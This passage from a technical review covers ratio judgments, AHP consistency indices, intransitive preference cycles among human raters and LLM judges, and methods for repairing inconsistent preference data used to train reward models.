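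The exponential formula is also only approximate. If it were exact, ratio judgments would be multiplicative, because exp(a) × exp(b) = exp(a + b), but multiplicativity failed for loudness. Birnbaum also found systematic departures from the formula, especially for pairs that people judged nearly equal. Developers could estimate a separate gap for each number word instead of assuming that "twice" means a gap proportional to ln 2. This requires only that a rater always use a given word for the same gap.

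Another option is to ask raters for ratios of differences. A rater might say, for example, that the improvement from answer B to answer A is three times as large as the improvement from answer D to answer C. The two pairs could come from different prompts, so these judgments would help set a common unit across prompts. It is unknown whether raters could judge improvements in answers as well as they judge distances between cities.

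### Judging the acceptability of sentences

Linguists have used magnitude estimation to measure how acceptable a sentence sounds, a quality that has no physical measure. Bard, Robertson and Sorace introduced the method to the field in 1996. *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments* (Keller, 2003) says the method gives fine-grained results that repeat well within and between speakers.

Keller looked for a substitute for physical intensity. Thirty-four native German speakers judged sentences that broke between zero and five word-order rules. They chose a number for a moderately acceptable reference sentence and scored the others in proportion to it. With S for the number of broken rules, the best-fitting curve for acceptability was

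ψ = 2.21 − 1.21 S^0.36.

By this formula, the first broken rule lowers acceptability by 1.21, from 2.21 to 1.00, and the second lowers it by another 0.34. The curve fit better than a straight line (a correlation of 0.78 versus 0.67, adjusted for the number of parameters). It fit better still (0.85) when Keller gave each rule its own weight, because misplacing a verb lowered acceptability much more than misplacing a pronoun did.

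This result shows that the judgments are orderly, but it doesn't show that they are ratios. Acceptability has no natural zero, so Keller had to estimate the starting value of 2.21 from the data, and a different constant would change every ratio. The number of broken rules also depends on linguistic theory, so it isn't an independent measurement like sound pressure.

In 2011, Sprouse ran a more direct test by adapting Narens's commutativity test to sentences. Schütze and Sprouse (2011), in *Judgment Data*, report that participants could not make ratio comparisons of acceptability. They suggest this may be because acceptability has no meaningful zero, since it is unclear what a complete absence of acceptability would be.

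The subtraction theory cannot fully explain this result. Easterliness also has no zero, yet people gave orderly "ratios" of it. A person who adds a fixed amount for each number word should also pass a commutativity test. If acceptability judgments fail that test, "twice as acceptable" may mean different steps in different parts of the scale, and taking logarithms would not correct that.

The reference sentence causes further problems. *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, a conference abstract covering about 20 experiments, reports that results with one reference sentence did not predict the values people gave with another. People also tended to score ungrammatical sentences below the reference even when the reference was less acceptable. Perhaps they first decided whether a sentence was grammatical and then chose a number on the matching side of the reference.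 If raters of AI answers did the same with factual errors, they might score every answer containing one below the reference, however bad the reference was.

Schütze and Sprouse add that people reuse a few round numbers, often multiples of five or ten, and may be treating magnitude estimation as a rating scale without an upper limit. They cite a comparison by Weskott and Fanselow in which magnitude estimation was no more sensitive than an ordinary rating scale but had more variance.

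### From loudness to the quality of answers

Loudness is an unusually favourable case for ratio judgments because it has a true zero and a listener can adjust a tone in small steps until it sounds right. If spoken numbers are distorted even there, they are unlikely to be accurate for answer quality. Commutativity is less likely to carry over to answer quality, because the evidence for it comes from sensations that vary continuously along one dimension. One answer can be more accurate but less clear than another, so "twice as good" may depend on which qualities a rater has in mind.

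Birnbaum's finding is more likely to apply to answers, since it covers adjectives and locations as well as sensations. It is also easier to test, because nobody has to adjust an answer until it is exactly twice as good. Raters could judge all pairs from a set of seven answers to the same prompt, first by how many times as good one answer is as the other and then by how large the difference is. If both instructions produce the same ranking of pairs, raters are probably using one operation for both. The answers would have to vary enough in quality for ratios and differences to give clearly different rankings, and each pair would need several judgments to keep random error from hiding the pattern.

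## How the consistency indices of the Analytic Hierarchy Process work

If a rater's numbers are true ratios, they multiply correctly. Few people manage this exactly, so researchers need a measure of how far a set of judgments departs from this. The best-known measure comes from the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a decision method that Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977.

AHP divides a decision into levels. For someone buying a house, criteria such as price and location form one level and the houses form the level below. The buyer compares the criteria in pairs by importance, then compares the houses in pairs on each criterion. AHP converts each set of comparisons into weights. It then scores each house by multiplying the house's weight on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adding the results.

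For each comparison, the buyer chooses a phrase that stands for a number. On the scale in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026), "equally preferable" is 1, "weakly more preferable" is 3, "strongly more preferable" is 5 and "absolutely more preferable" is 9, and other whole numbers stand for judgments in between. AHP treats these numbers as ratios, so a 3 means "three times as good".

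### From a comparison matrix to weights

The ratios go into a comparison matrix with a row and a column for each item. The entry a_ij is the ratio of item i's quality to item j's. The entry a_ji is its reciprocal, and the diagonal entries are 1. Filling in the matrix for n items takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, which is 3 for three items and 45 for ten.

Suppose a rater judges answer A to be twice as good as B, B three times as good as C, and A six times as good as C:

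| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 reproduce every entry. Saaty's method finds them using the products of each entry in a row and the weight of the item in that column. For A's row, the products are 1 × 0.6, 2 × 0.3 and 6 × 0.1. Each estimates A's weight through a different item, and here all three are 0.6. They add up to 1.8, three times A's weight. The products in the other two rows also add up to three times the weight of their item.

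With M for the matrix and w for the list of weights, this property is

M w = λ w,

where λ is 3. Mathematicians call w an eigenvector of the matrix and λ its eigenvalue. If the judgments conflict, no weights can reproduce every entry, but exactly one set of positive weights that add up to 1 still satisfies the equation. This is the principal eigenvector, and its eigenvalue, λmax, is the largest one the matrix has. AHP uses the principal eigenvector as the weights.

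A rival method, logarithmic least squares, looks for the weights that best fit

ln a_ij = ln w_i − ln w_j + error.

This is closer to how a reward model would use ratio judgments, because ln w takes the place of the score. Each item's weight is then proportional to the geometric mean of its row. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement* cites a proof that the two methods give nearly the same weights when the errors are small. With three items, the two methods always give the same weights.

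### The consistency index and the consistency ratio

Saaty proved that λmax is never smaller than n, the number of items, and that it equals n only if the ratios multiply correctly for every three items. The consistency index is the excess over n, divided by n − 1:

CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1).

The index can also be calculated from the gaps between the judgments and the fitted weights. Let ε_ij be the rater's number divided by the ratio of the two weights, so that ε_ij is 1 for a perfect fit. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, show that

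CI = Σ (ε_ij + 1/ε_ij − 2) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all pairs. A number and its inverse always add up to more than 2 unless both are 1. Errors in either direction therefore raise the index, and they cannot cancel out.

Random judgments give a higher index when there are more items, so Saaty divided CI by a random index. To calculate it, a computer fills the upper half of many matrices with numbers from 1 to 9 and their inverses, all 17 values being equally likely, and averages the resulting CIs. Saaty's random index is 0.58 for three items, 0.90 for four, 1.12 for five and 1.49 for ten. The result of the division is the consistency ratio:

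CR = CI / random index.

A ratio of 0 means perfect consistency, and a ratio of 1 means the judgments are as inconsistent as random numbers. Saaty advised accepting a matrix if the ratio is at most 0.1 and otherwise asking the person to revise their judgments.

### Why 0.1?

Obata and Shiraishi point out that the 0.1 limit had no theoretical basis. Saaty first applied it to CI and later applied the same number to CR. This change lowered the highest acceptable CI from 0.1 to 0.058 for three items and raised it to 0.149 for ten. In 1994 Saaty revised the CR limit to 0.05 for three items and 0.08 for four. *Dynamic thresholds of geometric consistency index associated with pairwise comparison matrix* (2022) discusses these and other thresholds.

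If a rater's errors on the logarithms of the ratios are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, then for small errors CI averages about σ²(n − 2)/(2n). A consistency ratio at the limit of 0.1 then corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, whether there are three items or ten, so the random index makes matrices of different sizes roughly comparable. But a σ of 0.6 means that a typical judgment is too high or too low by a factor of 1.8, which is a large error if the true ratio is 2.

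The random index also depends on the scale from 1 to 9. In magnitude estimation, where people may use any number, it is unclear which random numbers to compare against. The scale can even make accurate raters look inconsistent. Someone who correctly judges A to be five times as good as B, and B five times as good as C, cannot report 25 for A over C. The closest available number is 9, which gives a consistency ratio of 0.101, just over the limit. Saaty advised comparing only items that are not too far apart. Even then, the product of two values on the scale is often not on the scale itself. Obata and Shiraishi report that only 343 of the 24 million possible matrices for four items are perfectly consistent.

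Researchers nevertheless use the limit to decide whose judgments to keep. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) required a consistency ratio below 0.1 for a dataset of legal questions and removed 12 of 20 sets of annotations as invalid or inconsistent.

### A clear order that fails and a cycle that passes

With three items, the index depends on a single number,

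t = a12 · a23 / a13,

which compares the ratio implied by two judgments with the one the rater reported directly. If the judgments are consistent, t is 1. From the general equation that Obata and Shiraishi give for λ, the three-item case is

λ³ − 3λ² = t + 1/t − 2.

To solve it, write u for the cube root of t and try λ = 1 + u + 1/u. Then

(λ − 1)³ = (u + 1/u)³ = t + 1/t + 3(λ − 1).

Expanding the left side and collecting terms gives the equation above, so

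λmax = 1 + t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3).

Suppose one rater says that A is three times as good as B, B is three times as good as C, and A is three times as good as C. Another says that A is 1.2 times as good as B, B is 1.2 times as good as C, and C is 1.2 times as good as A, which is an intransitive cycle.

| | First rater (3, 3, 3) | Second rater (cycle of 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| t | 3 | 1.2³ = 1.728 |
| λmax | 1 + 1.442 + 0.693 = 3.136 | 1 + 1.2 + 0.833 = 3.033 |
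| CI | 0.068 | 0.017 |
| CR, with a random index of 0.58 | 0.117 | 0.029 |
| Verdict at 0.1 | Fails | Passes |

The first rater ranks A over B over C but fails because the first two judgments imply that A is nine times as good as C. The second rater's judgments form a cycle, so they give no order, yet they pass even at the stricter limit of 0.05. At the usual limit, a cycle passes if each ratio in it is at most about 1.4.

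The consistency ratio therefore measures how far the ratios depart from multiplicative consistency, and a low value doesn't rule out intransitive cycles. Passing the second rater is reasonable if the purpose is to estimate weights, because the three judgments are all close to 1, the fitted weights are equal, and the answers may well be about equally good. But a researcher who wants to know whether raters' preferences form cycles has to check for them directly.

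Whether a rater passes can also depend on the number assigned to a phrase. The first rater may have chosen "weakly more preferable" three times. If that phrase stood for 2 instead of 3, the ratio would be 0.046 and the rater would pass. A rater who says "twice as good" whenever one answer is clearly better than another would also pass. With ten answers in a clear order, this rater gets a ratio of 0.044, although nine doublings in a row should make the best answer 512 times as good as the worst.

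Yang and colleagues apply the index to judgments without strengths. They ask a language model which of two grading criteria matters more and enter the same ratio for every clear preference. They note that even a perfectly transitive set of such preferences is inconsistent, so they treat the index as a relative measure of contradiction. This is sensible when the ratio is fixed. If every preference is entered as 3, a cycle of three criteria has a consistency ratio of 1.15, about ten times that of a transitive order. Cycles go undetected only when their ratios are small.

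### How the indices treat one bad judgment

For three items, the choice of index hardly matters. *On Saaty's and Koczkodaj's inconsistencies of pairwise comparison matrices* (Bozóki and Rapcsák, 2008) shows that each value of Saaty's ratio then corresponds to exactly one value of Koczkodaj's index. With more items, there are many triads (sets of three items), and the indices combine them differently.

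The geometric consistency index measures the gaps that remain after fitting weights by logarithmic least squares:

GCI = 2 / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) · Σ (ln ε_ij)².

Crawford and Williams proposed the geometric consistency index, and Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez later named it, according to *Inconsistency indices for incomplete pairwise comparisons matrices* (2019). It equals one-third of the average of (ln t)² over all triads. Saaty's index is also roughly an average.

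Koczkodaj's index uses only the worst triad. With T for the larger of t and 1/t in that triad,

K = 1 − 1/T.

*Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (Brunelli, 2015) gives Koczkodaj's proposed limit on K as one-third, which allows a T of up to 1.5. This is much stricter than Saaty's limit, which allows a T of up to 2.76 for three items. The cycle of 1.2 has a K of 0.42 and fails, but a cycle of 1.1 has a K of 0.25 and passes, so Koczkodaj's index does not test for intransitivity either.

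Suppose a rater's judgments are perfectly consistent except for one reversed comparison, entered as 1/3 instead of 3. That entry is wrong by a factor of 9, and so is t in every triad that includes it.

| Items | Judgments | Consistency ratio | GCI | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 1.61 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

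With seven or more items, the matrix passes Saaty's test despite the reversed judgment, because the correct judgments dilute the error. This is acceptable when estimating weights, since one error among 45 judgments changes them little. But if each judgment becomes a separate training label, the reversed label stays in the data.

Koczkodaj's index stays at 0.89 regardless of the number of items, and the worst triad helps locate the error. But a rater who makes one mistake gets the same score as a rater whose every triad is that inconsistent. A threshold on the index also becomes harder to meet as the number of items grows, because ten items form 120 triads and one bad triad is enough to fail. *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which averages reflect every judgment but hide extremes. A researcher could report an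 average to describe the rater and the worst triad to find mistakes.

### When every item has the same reference

All these indices need judgments that can contradict each other. If a rater compares B, C and D only with A, those judgments can't conflict. For example, suppose the rater says B is twice as good as A and C is four times as good as A. This implies that C is twice as good as B, but the rater never compares B and C directly. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) explains the general rule that if the comparisons connect all the items without forming a loop, the missing entries can always be filled in so that the matrix is perfectly consistent.

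Magnitude estimation with a single reference item is this design. Bernasconi and colleagues observe that it produces one row of a comparison matrix and imposes consistency on the rest. The consistency ratio of such data would be 0 even if the rater chose the numbers at random or had the kind of constant bias that Fagot and Pokorny modelled. Consistency in a study that uses one reference is therefore not evidence that the replies are ratios.

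Adding comparisons makes contradictions possible. For ten answers, comparing each with a single reference chosen from among them requires 9 judgments, while comparing all pairs requires 45. The best-worst method requires 17, because raters compare every answer with both the best and the worst. These judgments form eight triads, all of which include the direct comparison of the best answer with the worst, so an error in that judgment affects every triad.

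A loop can be longer than a triad. Judging two answers against the same two references, as in the ratio-of-ratios test, forms a loop of four items without comparing the answers directly.

When some comparisons are missing, the usual random index is too high. The standard method fills each gap with the value that makes the matrix as consistent as possible, which lowers CI for random judgments too. Csató and Bozóki give an approximate correction for m missing comparisons:

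random index ≈ (1 − 2m / ((n − 1)(n − 2))) × random index of the full matrix.

For ten items, the correction reaches 0 when 36 comparisons are missing, which leaves the nine of a single-reference design.

The random index also depends on which judgments are missing. Ágoston and Csató (2025), in *Refined thresholds for inconsistency*, give an example with four items and four judgments in a loop. The first item is judged twice as good as the second, the second four times as good as the third, and the third twice as good as the fourth. Together these imply that the first is 16 times as good as the fourth, but the direct judgment is 5. The CI is 0.0284. Dividing it by 0.306, the average random index for four items with two missing judgments, gives a ratio of 0.093, which passes. But the random index for this particular loop is 0.265, which raises the ratio to 0.107, so the same judgments fail.

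Even with the more exact random index, a rater who answered at random would pass the test about one time in six. Ágoston and Csató checked all 83,521 ways of filling in the four judgments and found that 16% were acceptable. A short consistency check in an annotation task would also be easy to pass by luck, so researchers would need to repeat it with several sets of answers before drawing conclusions about a rater.

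### Consistent numbers that are wrong

Comparing every pair does not reveal all errors. Suppose the true values of answers A, B and C are in the ratio 4:2:1, but a rater reports the square root of every true ratio. The rater then calls A √2 (about 1.41) times as good as B, B √2 times as good as C, and A twice as good as C. Since √2 × √2 = 2, the matrix is perfectly consistent, but its weights are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 instead of the correct 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

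This works for any exponent k, because

(w_i / w_j)^k × (w_j / w_l)^k = (w_i / w_l)^k.

If all raters raise their ratios to the same power, only the unit of the reward model's scores changes. But if one rater squares every ratio and another takes the square root, the first rater's score gaps are four times as large as the second's. Both raters have a consistency ratio of 0, so the index cannot be used to put their scores on a common scale.

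An exponent does affect the index when the judgments are already inconsistent. Taking the square root of the first rater's three judgments turns each 3 into 1.73 and lowers the consistency ratio from 0.117 to 0.029, about the same as for the cycle of 1.2. The square root does not change the order or the pattern of contradiction. Raters who stay close to 1 therefore look more consistent than raters who use large numbers, and a filter based on the index would tend to keep the more cautious raters.

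Other distortions do make a matrix inconsistent, even if the rater makes no random errors. With Bernasconi and Seri's function W, which converts a reported number into the perceived ratio, an entry in the comparison matrix is

a_ij = W⁻¹(w_i / w_j) · e_ij,

where W⁻¹ converts the perceived ratio back into a spoken number and e_ij is random error. Saaty's method assumes that W changes nothing and attributes all inconsistency to e_ij.

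In *A re-examination of the algebraic properties of the AHP* (2011), Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri expanded λmax and the weights to second order around a perfectly consistent matrix, which let them separate the effect of random error from that of W. The consistency index contains both effects, and they conclude that it is of limited use for judging how good an estimated ratio scale is.

The three-item case shows how a distortion gets into the index. Bernasconi and colleagues approximate the distorted logarithm of a ratio as z + βz³, where z = ln(w_i / w_j) and β is the strength of the distortion. Because z13 = z12 + z23, most of the terms cancel, leaving

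ln t = −3β · z12 · z23 · z13 + (random errors).

The first term depends on how far apart the items are, and doubling all the gaps makes it eight times as large. For small distortions, the index grows with the square of ln t, so the first term's contribution to the index becomes about 64 times as large. The same rater, with the same habits, can therefore pass the consistency check on a set of similar answers and fail it on a set of very different ones.

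A systematic distortion can also be too small for the index to detect. In the loudness experiments, doubling a tone's loudness and then tripling it had about the same effect as making the tone "nine times as loud". Judgments of 2, 3 and 9 have a t of 0.67 and a consistency ratio of 0.016, far below the limit. Ellermeier and Faulhammer could detect this violation of multiplicativity because they averaged repeated adjustments of the same tones, whereas a comparison matrix usually has one judgment per pair.

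Saaty knew that consistency does not prove accuracy. *Ratio Scales Are Fundamental in Decision Making* (Saaty, 1996) calls consistency "a necessary but not a sufficient condition" for a valid scale. Bernasconi and colleagues' analysis implies that consistency is not strictly necessary either, because commutative judgments can still yield a ratio scale once W is known.

They therefore propose estimating W together with the weights and correcting the numbers. In their experiment on distances between Italian cities, W accounted for more of the inconsistency than random error did, and Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2014) found the same for group decisions. If this also holds for judgments of AI answers, asking raters to revise their numbers until they pass the consistency check would be the wrong remedy. The raters might learn to report numbers that multiply correctly, but these could still be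 the true ratios raised to some power, an error the index cannot detect.

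## What raters' inconsistency and intransitive cycles reveal

Bernasconi and colleagues wanted to find out how much inconsistency comes from random error and how much from distorted numbers. They asked 69 economics students in Italy to compare five cities' distances from Milan, and paid them more for more accurate estimates. For each pair of cities, the students said which was further from Milan and how many times as far, as a whole number from 1 to 9. Palermo, the furthest city, is about seven times as far away as Turin, the nearest, so the scale was wide enough for every true ratio.

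### Random error and distorted ratios

Bernasconi and colleagues estimated the distances each student perceived, together with β, the strength of the distortion in the student's reports. Their formula for the logarithm of the reported ratio is z + βz³, where z is the logarithm of the perceived ratio. A β of 0 means no distortion, while a negative β shrinks large ratios but hardly changes small ones. Venice is 2.0 times as far from Milan as Turin is, Palermo is 3.6 times as far as Venice, and Palermo is 7.1 times as far as Turin. A student who perceived these ratios correctly but had a β of −0.05 would report 2.0, 3.2 and 4.9, or 2, 3 and 5 in whole numbers.

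For 47 of the 69 students, Bernasconi and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that β was 0. Most students understated the ratios, especially large ones, while only four tended to overstate them. Removing the estimated random error from the replies lowered λmax only a little, so the distortion caused most of the inconsistency. Removing the distortion as well brought λmax down to 5, its value for perfectly consistent judgments of five items. This was inevitable, because only the ratios of the estimated distances remained, and those always multiply correctly.

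The split between error and distortion is less certain for individual students. Each student's ten replies were used to estimate five quantities (four relative distances and β), so β may have absorbed some random error. But random error alone would not make most students err in the same direction. The restriction to whole numbers probably doesn't explain it either, since an earlier experiment that allowed any number gave similar results.

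If raters of AI answers compress ratios in this way, a reward model trained on their numbers would undervalue the largest improvements. When a rater reports a ratio of 7.1 as 4.9, the score gap is a fifth too small, while the gap for a ratio of 2 stays almost correct.

### Consistency by task and number of items

Questions about distance have correct answers, but the quality of an AI answer is partly a matter of taste. Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues (2013) compared these two kinds of judgment in *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*. They had 227 students in Budapest each fill in two comparison matrices, one for the areas of countries on an imaginary map and one for how much they liked various summer houses.

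| Items | Judgments per matrix | Average consistency ratio, countries | Average consistency ratio, houses | Matrices with an intransitive cycle, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.007 | 0.091 | 1 of 137 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.008 | 0.103 | 7 of 157 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.014 | 0.126 | 30 of 160 |

The averages for six items imply, by the small-error approximation, that a typical judgment was off by a factor of about 1.2 for countries and 1.9 for houses. Taste may not explain the whole difference, because for the houses students also received Saaty's scale from 1 to 9. The scale may have encouraged larger numbers, which raise the consistency ratio.

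The consistency ratio rose almost steadily as students worked through the questions because each new judgment gave them more chances to contradict themselves, not because fatigue made them less consistent. With six houses, the ratio averaged about 0.05 after 10 of the 15 judgments and about 0.10 at the end. But Bozóki and colleagues divided by the random index for a complete matrix, which is too high when judgments are missing. Ágoston and Csató's later correction for missing judgments doubles the earlier figure, to about the same as the final one. The order of the questions made no difference.

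Intransitive cycles were much rarer than inconsistent ratios. The published counts total 88 cycles among roughly 12,600 triads, or 0.7%, whereas coin flips would produce cycles in 25%. Of the 38 matrices with a cycle, 34 were about houses, and ten passed Saaty's limit of 0.1. People can therefore order items almost without contradiction even when their ratios are off by a factor of nearly two. This supports the usual practice of collecting choices when only the order matters.

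Ratios can be much less consistent when the items differ enormously. Nuño Sempere describes an extreme case in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022). Six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, compared the value of 15 works, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. One researcher judged the ratios between neighbouring works in a chain to be 2, 100 and 2, which implies a ratio of 400 between the ends, but directly judged that ratio to be 33.

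The researchers ranked the work in fairly similar orders, but the ranges of their values differed widely. One researcher judged the most valuable work to be about 10^5 times as valuable as the least, while another put the ratio above 10^12. The researcher with the wider range had paid particular attention to consistency, but this did not bring their values closer to other people's. Some participants were also unsure what "value" meant, and all of them spent only an hour or two on the task.

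This exercise cannot show how often such judgments form cycles, because Sempere's software sorted the works as the researchers compared them and never presented a comparison that could complete a cycle.

### Language models as raters

Language models' ratios are often inconsistent too. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CritLens*, built a tool that uses a language model to turn product reviews into an AHP decision model. They had GPT-5.2 list criteria for 20 decisions, such as choosing a hotel, and fill in matrices comparing the criteria's importance. Only 67 of the 117 matrices (57.3%) had a consistency ratio of 0.1 or less. The average ratio was 0.105, close to the students' average for six houses, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

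*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older OpenAI models as judges of answers from sets of three language models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on 4.0% of the prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.4% when they were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% however much the models differed, a little below the 25% expected from coin flips. Xu and colleagues think GPT-3.5-Turbo could not tell the answers apart and relied mostly on their position in the prompt.

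These contradictions largely averaged out when Xu and colleagues combined GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, with each pair judged in both orders. They found no cycles among 20 models. A judge's preferences can therefore be inconsistent on individual prompts and still give a transitive ranking of models. This is less reassuring for reward models, which learn from judgments on individual prompts.

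*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure: 68% non-transitivity for the judge Qwen2.5-Max on questions with seven answers each. This is the share of answers that belong to at least one cycle, not the share of triads that are cycles, and a single long cycle can include all seven. The paper also treats a pair as tied if the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, all three answers count as non-transitive. The figure therefore includes position bias and near-ties as well as strict cycles.

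### Four sources of a cycle

A cycle can come from a slip, such as clicking on the wrong answer. Suppose a rater ranks A over B over C but makes the wrong choice with probability e on each pair. A cycle appears if only the choice between A and C is wrong, or if only that choice is right. The probability is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

With a 10% error rate, 9% of triads would be cycles even though the rater's true preferences are perfectly transitive.

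Near-ties can also produce cycles. A rater who sees almost no difference between three answers may choose differently each time, and if the choices were random, a quarter of triads would be cycles. This fits GPT-4-Turbo's higher rate of cycles when it judges models of similar quality. Ratio judgments can help identify such cycles, because a rater who considers two answers nearly equal should report a ratio close to 1.

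A rater can also produce a cycle without making mistakes, by switching criteria between pairs. For example, a rater might choose the more accurate answer if the accuracy scores differ by at least 2 points, and otherwise choose the clearer one.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 1 |

The rater prefers A to B and B to C for clarity, but prefers C to A for accuracy, because the accuracy gap between them reaches 2 points. The rater will make the same choices every time.

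Amos Tversky produced such cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). People chose between gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps while the prize fell. Some preferred the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, but preferred the better chance when they were far apart. Tversky had screened 18 people for this tendency and tested eight of them, so the experiment shows that stable cycles are possible but not that they are common.

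Finally, cycles can appear when researchers pool raters who are each perfectly transitive. The standard example is named after Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician:

| Rater | Order | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one, even though no rater has made an error or changed their mind.

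Cardinal judgments can remove this kind of cycle. Suppose each rater values their first, second and third choices at 4, 2 and 1. The three raters' ratios of A to B are then 2, 1/4 and 2, and their geometric mean is 1. The geometric means for the other two pairs are also 1, so the combined judgment is that all three answers are equally good. In general, if each rater's ratios are consistent and every rater judges every pair, the geometric means are consistent too.

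But this doesn't work if each rater sees only one pair, which is closer to how preference data look. If the first rater compares A with B, the second B with C, and the third C with A, each reports a ratio of 2. These ratios form a cycle with a consistency ratio of 0.43, more than four times Saaty's limit, even though each rater is perfectly consistent, because the index is measuring disagreement between raters rather than carelessness.

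### Telling the sources apart

Having raters judge the same pairs again helps to distinguish errors from stable cycles. A cycle caused by a slip will usually disappear on the second attempt, and judgments of near-ties will change from one attempt to the next, but a cycle caused by switching criteria will return.

Researchers can also use the repeats to estimate how many cycles errors alone would produce. If errors are independent and every choice is wrong with probability e, two attempts at the same pair disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), exactly twice the expected share of triads that are cycles. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people reversed 32% of their choices after three days, so under these assumptions 16% of triads would be cycles. A much higher rate would point to another cause. In practice, errors are more common on close pairs, so researchers should estimate the error rate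 for each pair separately.

Cycles that come only from pooling raters disappear when each rater is analysed separately. Asking raters to judge one criterion at a time can reveal cycles that come from switching between criteria. In the example with accuracy and clarity, the rater would rank the answers C, B, A for accuracy and A, B, C for clarity, and the cycle would disappear. The cycle may remain if the named criterion is itself a mixture, as "helpful" can be.

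| Source of the cycle | Same rater repeats the pairs | Each rater analysed separately | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually disappears | Remains | May reappear by chance |
| Near-tie | Comes and goes | Remains | May reappear by chance |
| Switching criteria | Returns | Remains | Disappears |
| Pooling raters | Returns in the pooled votes | Disappears | Depends on whether raters agree on that criterion |

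Even repeated choices can mislead, because one person can behave like the three raters in Condorcet's example. If someone's ranking is A, B, C on some days, B, C, A on others and C, A, B on the rest, their most frequent choices can form a cycle even though their preferences are transitive every day. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) and found that many of the datasets were compatible with transitive preferences that vary over time.

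Their test uses the fact that a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle. For any mixture of transitive rankings, the probabilities of the three choices must therefore satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

In Condorcet's example, each probability is 2/3 and the sum is exactly 2. If each were 0.8, the sum would be 2.4, which no mixture of transitive rankings could produce. At least 40% of the sets of judgments would have to be cycles. The same test works for votes pooled from many raters, so it can sometimes show that disagreement between raters does not fully explain the votes. A sum of 2 or less does not prove that every rater is transitive.

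Most preference data can't be used for any of these tests, because each answer is compared with only one other or reliable rater IDs are missing. Without triads, we can't infer anything about the raters from the absence of cycles.

### Discarding and repairing inconsistent judgments

Developers could delete contradictory judgments, exclude the raters who make them, change the numbers until they agree, or ask the raters to reconsider. All four can make the data more coherent without making them more accurate.

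Changing the numbers automatically is the riskiest option. The student described earlier reports distance ratios of 2, 3 and 5 when the true ones are 2.0, 3.6 and 7.1. These replies are slightly inconsistent, since 2 × 3 is 6 rather than 5. The nearest consistent ratios, by least squares on the logarithms, are 1.9, 2.8 and 5.3. This repair moves the third ratio closer to the truth but leaves it much too small, and it makes the other two worse. A correction for compressed ratios would have raised the numbers instead.

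Linares (2009), in *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, tested whether automatically removing inconsistencies from people's judgments helps them in practice. According to *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*, 18 students ranked cars with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), and an algorithm then removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking. Most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences better.

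Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction*, added a version in which people revised their own judgments. Their 31 participants compared the distances of five cities from Portsmouth. If a participant's matrix failed Saaty's consistency test, an analyst pointed out the most inconsistent judgment and asked whether they wanted to change it. The original ranking was closest to the true distances for 20 people, the revised ranking for nine, and the automatically repaired ranking for two.

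These figures understate how well revision did. Thirteen people changed nothing, so their original and revised rankings were identical. If all 13 were counted among the 20 whose original ranking was closest, then among the people who did revise, the original was closest for seven and the revised ranking for nine. So the experiment gives no good evidence that asking people to reconsider makes their judgments less accurate. Automatic repair, however, did badly. When participants compared ways of travelling to an airport, they had no clear preference between the three rankings.

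A high pass rate after repair is not evidence of improvement. In the CritLens study, an algorithm searched for consistent matrices close to GPT-5.2's original ones. All 117 matrices then passed, and the average consistency ratio fell from 0.105 to 0.007. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the new weights were more accurate or closer to what users wanted.

Yu and colleagues collected Qwen2.5-Max's judgments, ranked the answers within each cycle by their number of wins, and deleted the judgments that contradicted this ranking. They checked this filter against human preferences and trained a smaller judge on the remaining data, about 80% of the total. Their measure of non-transitivity fell from 64.3% for a judge trained on all the data to 50.5% for one trained on the filtered data. Deleting a random 20% instead made almost no difference, so the reduction did not come simply from using less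 data.

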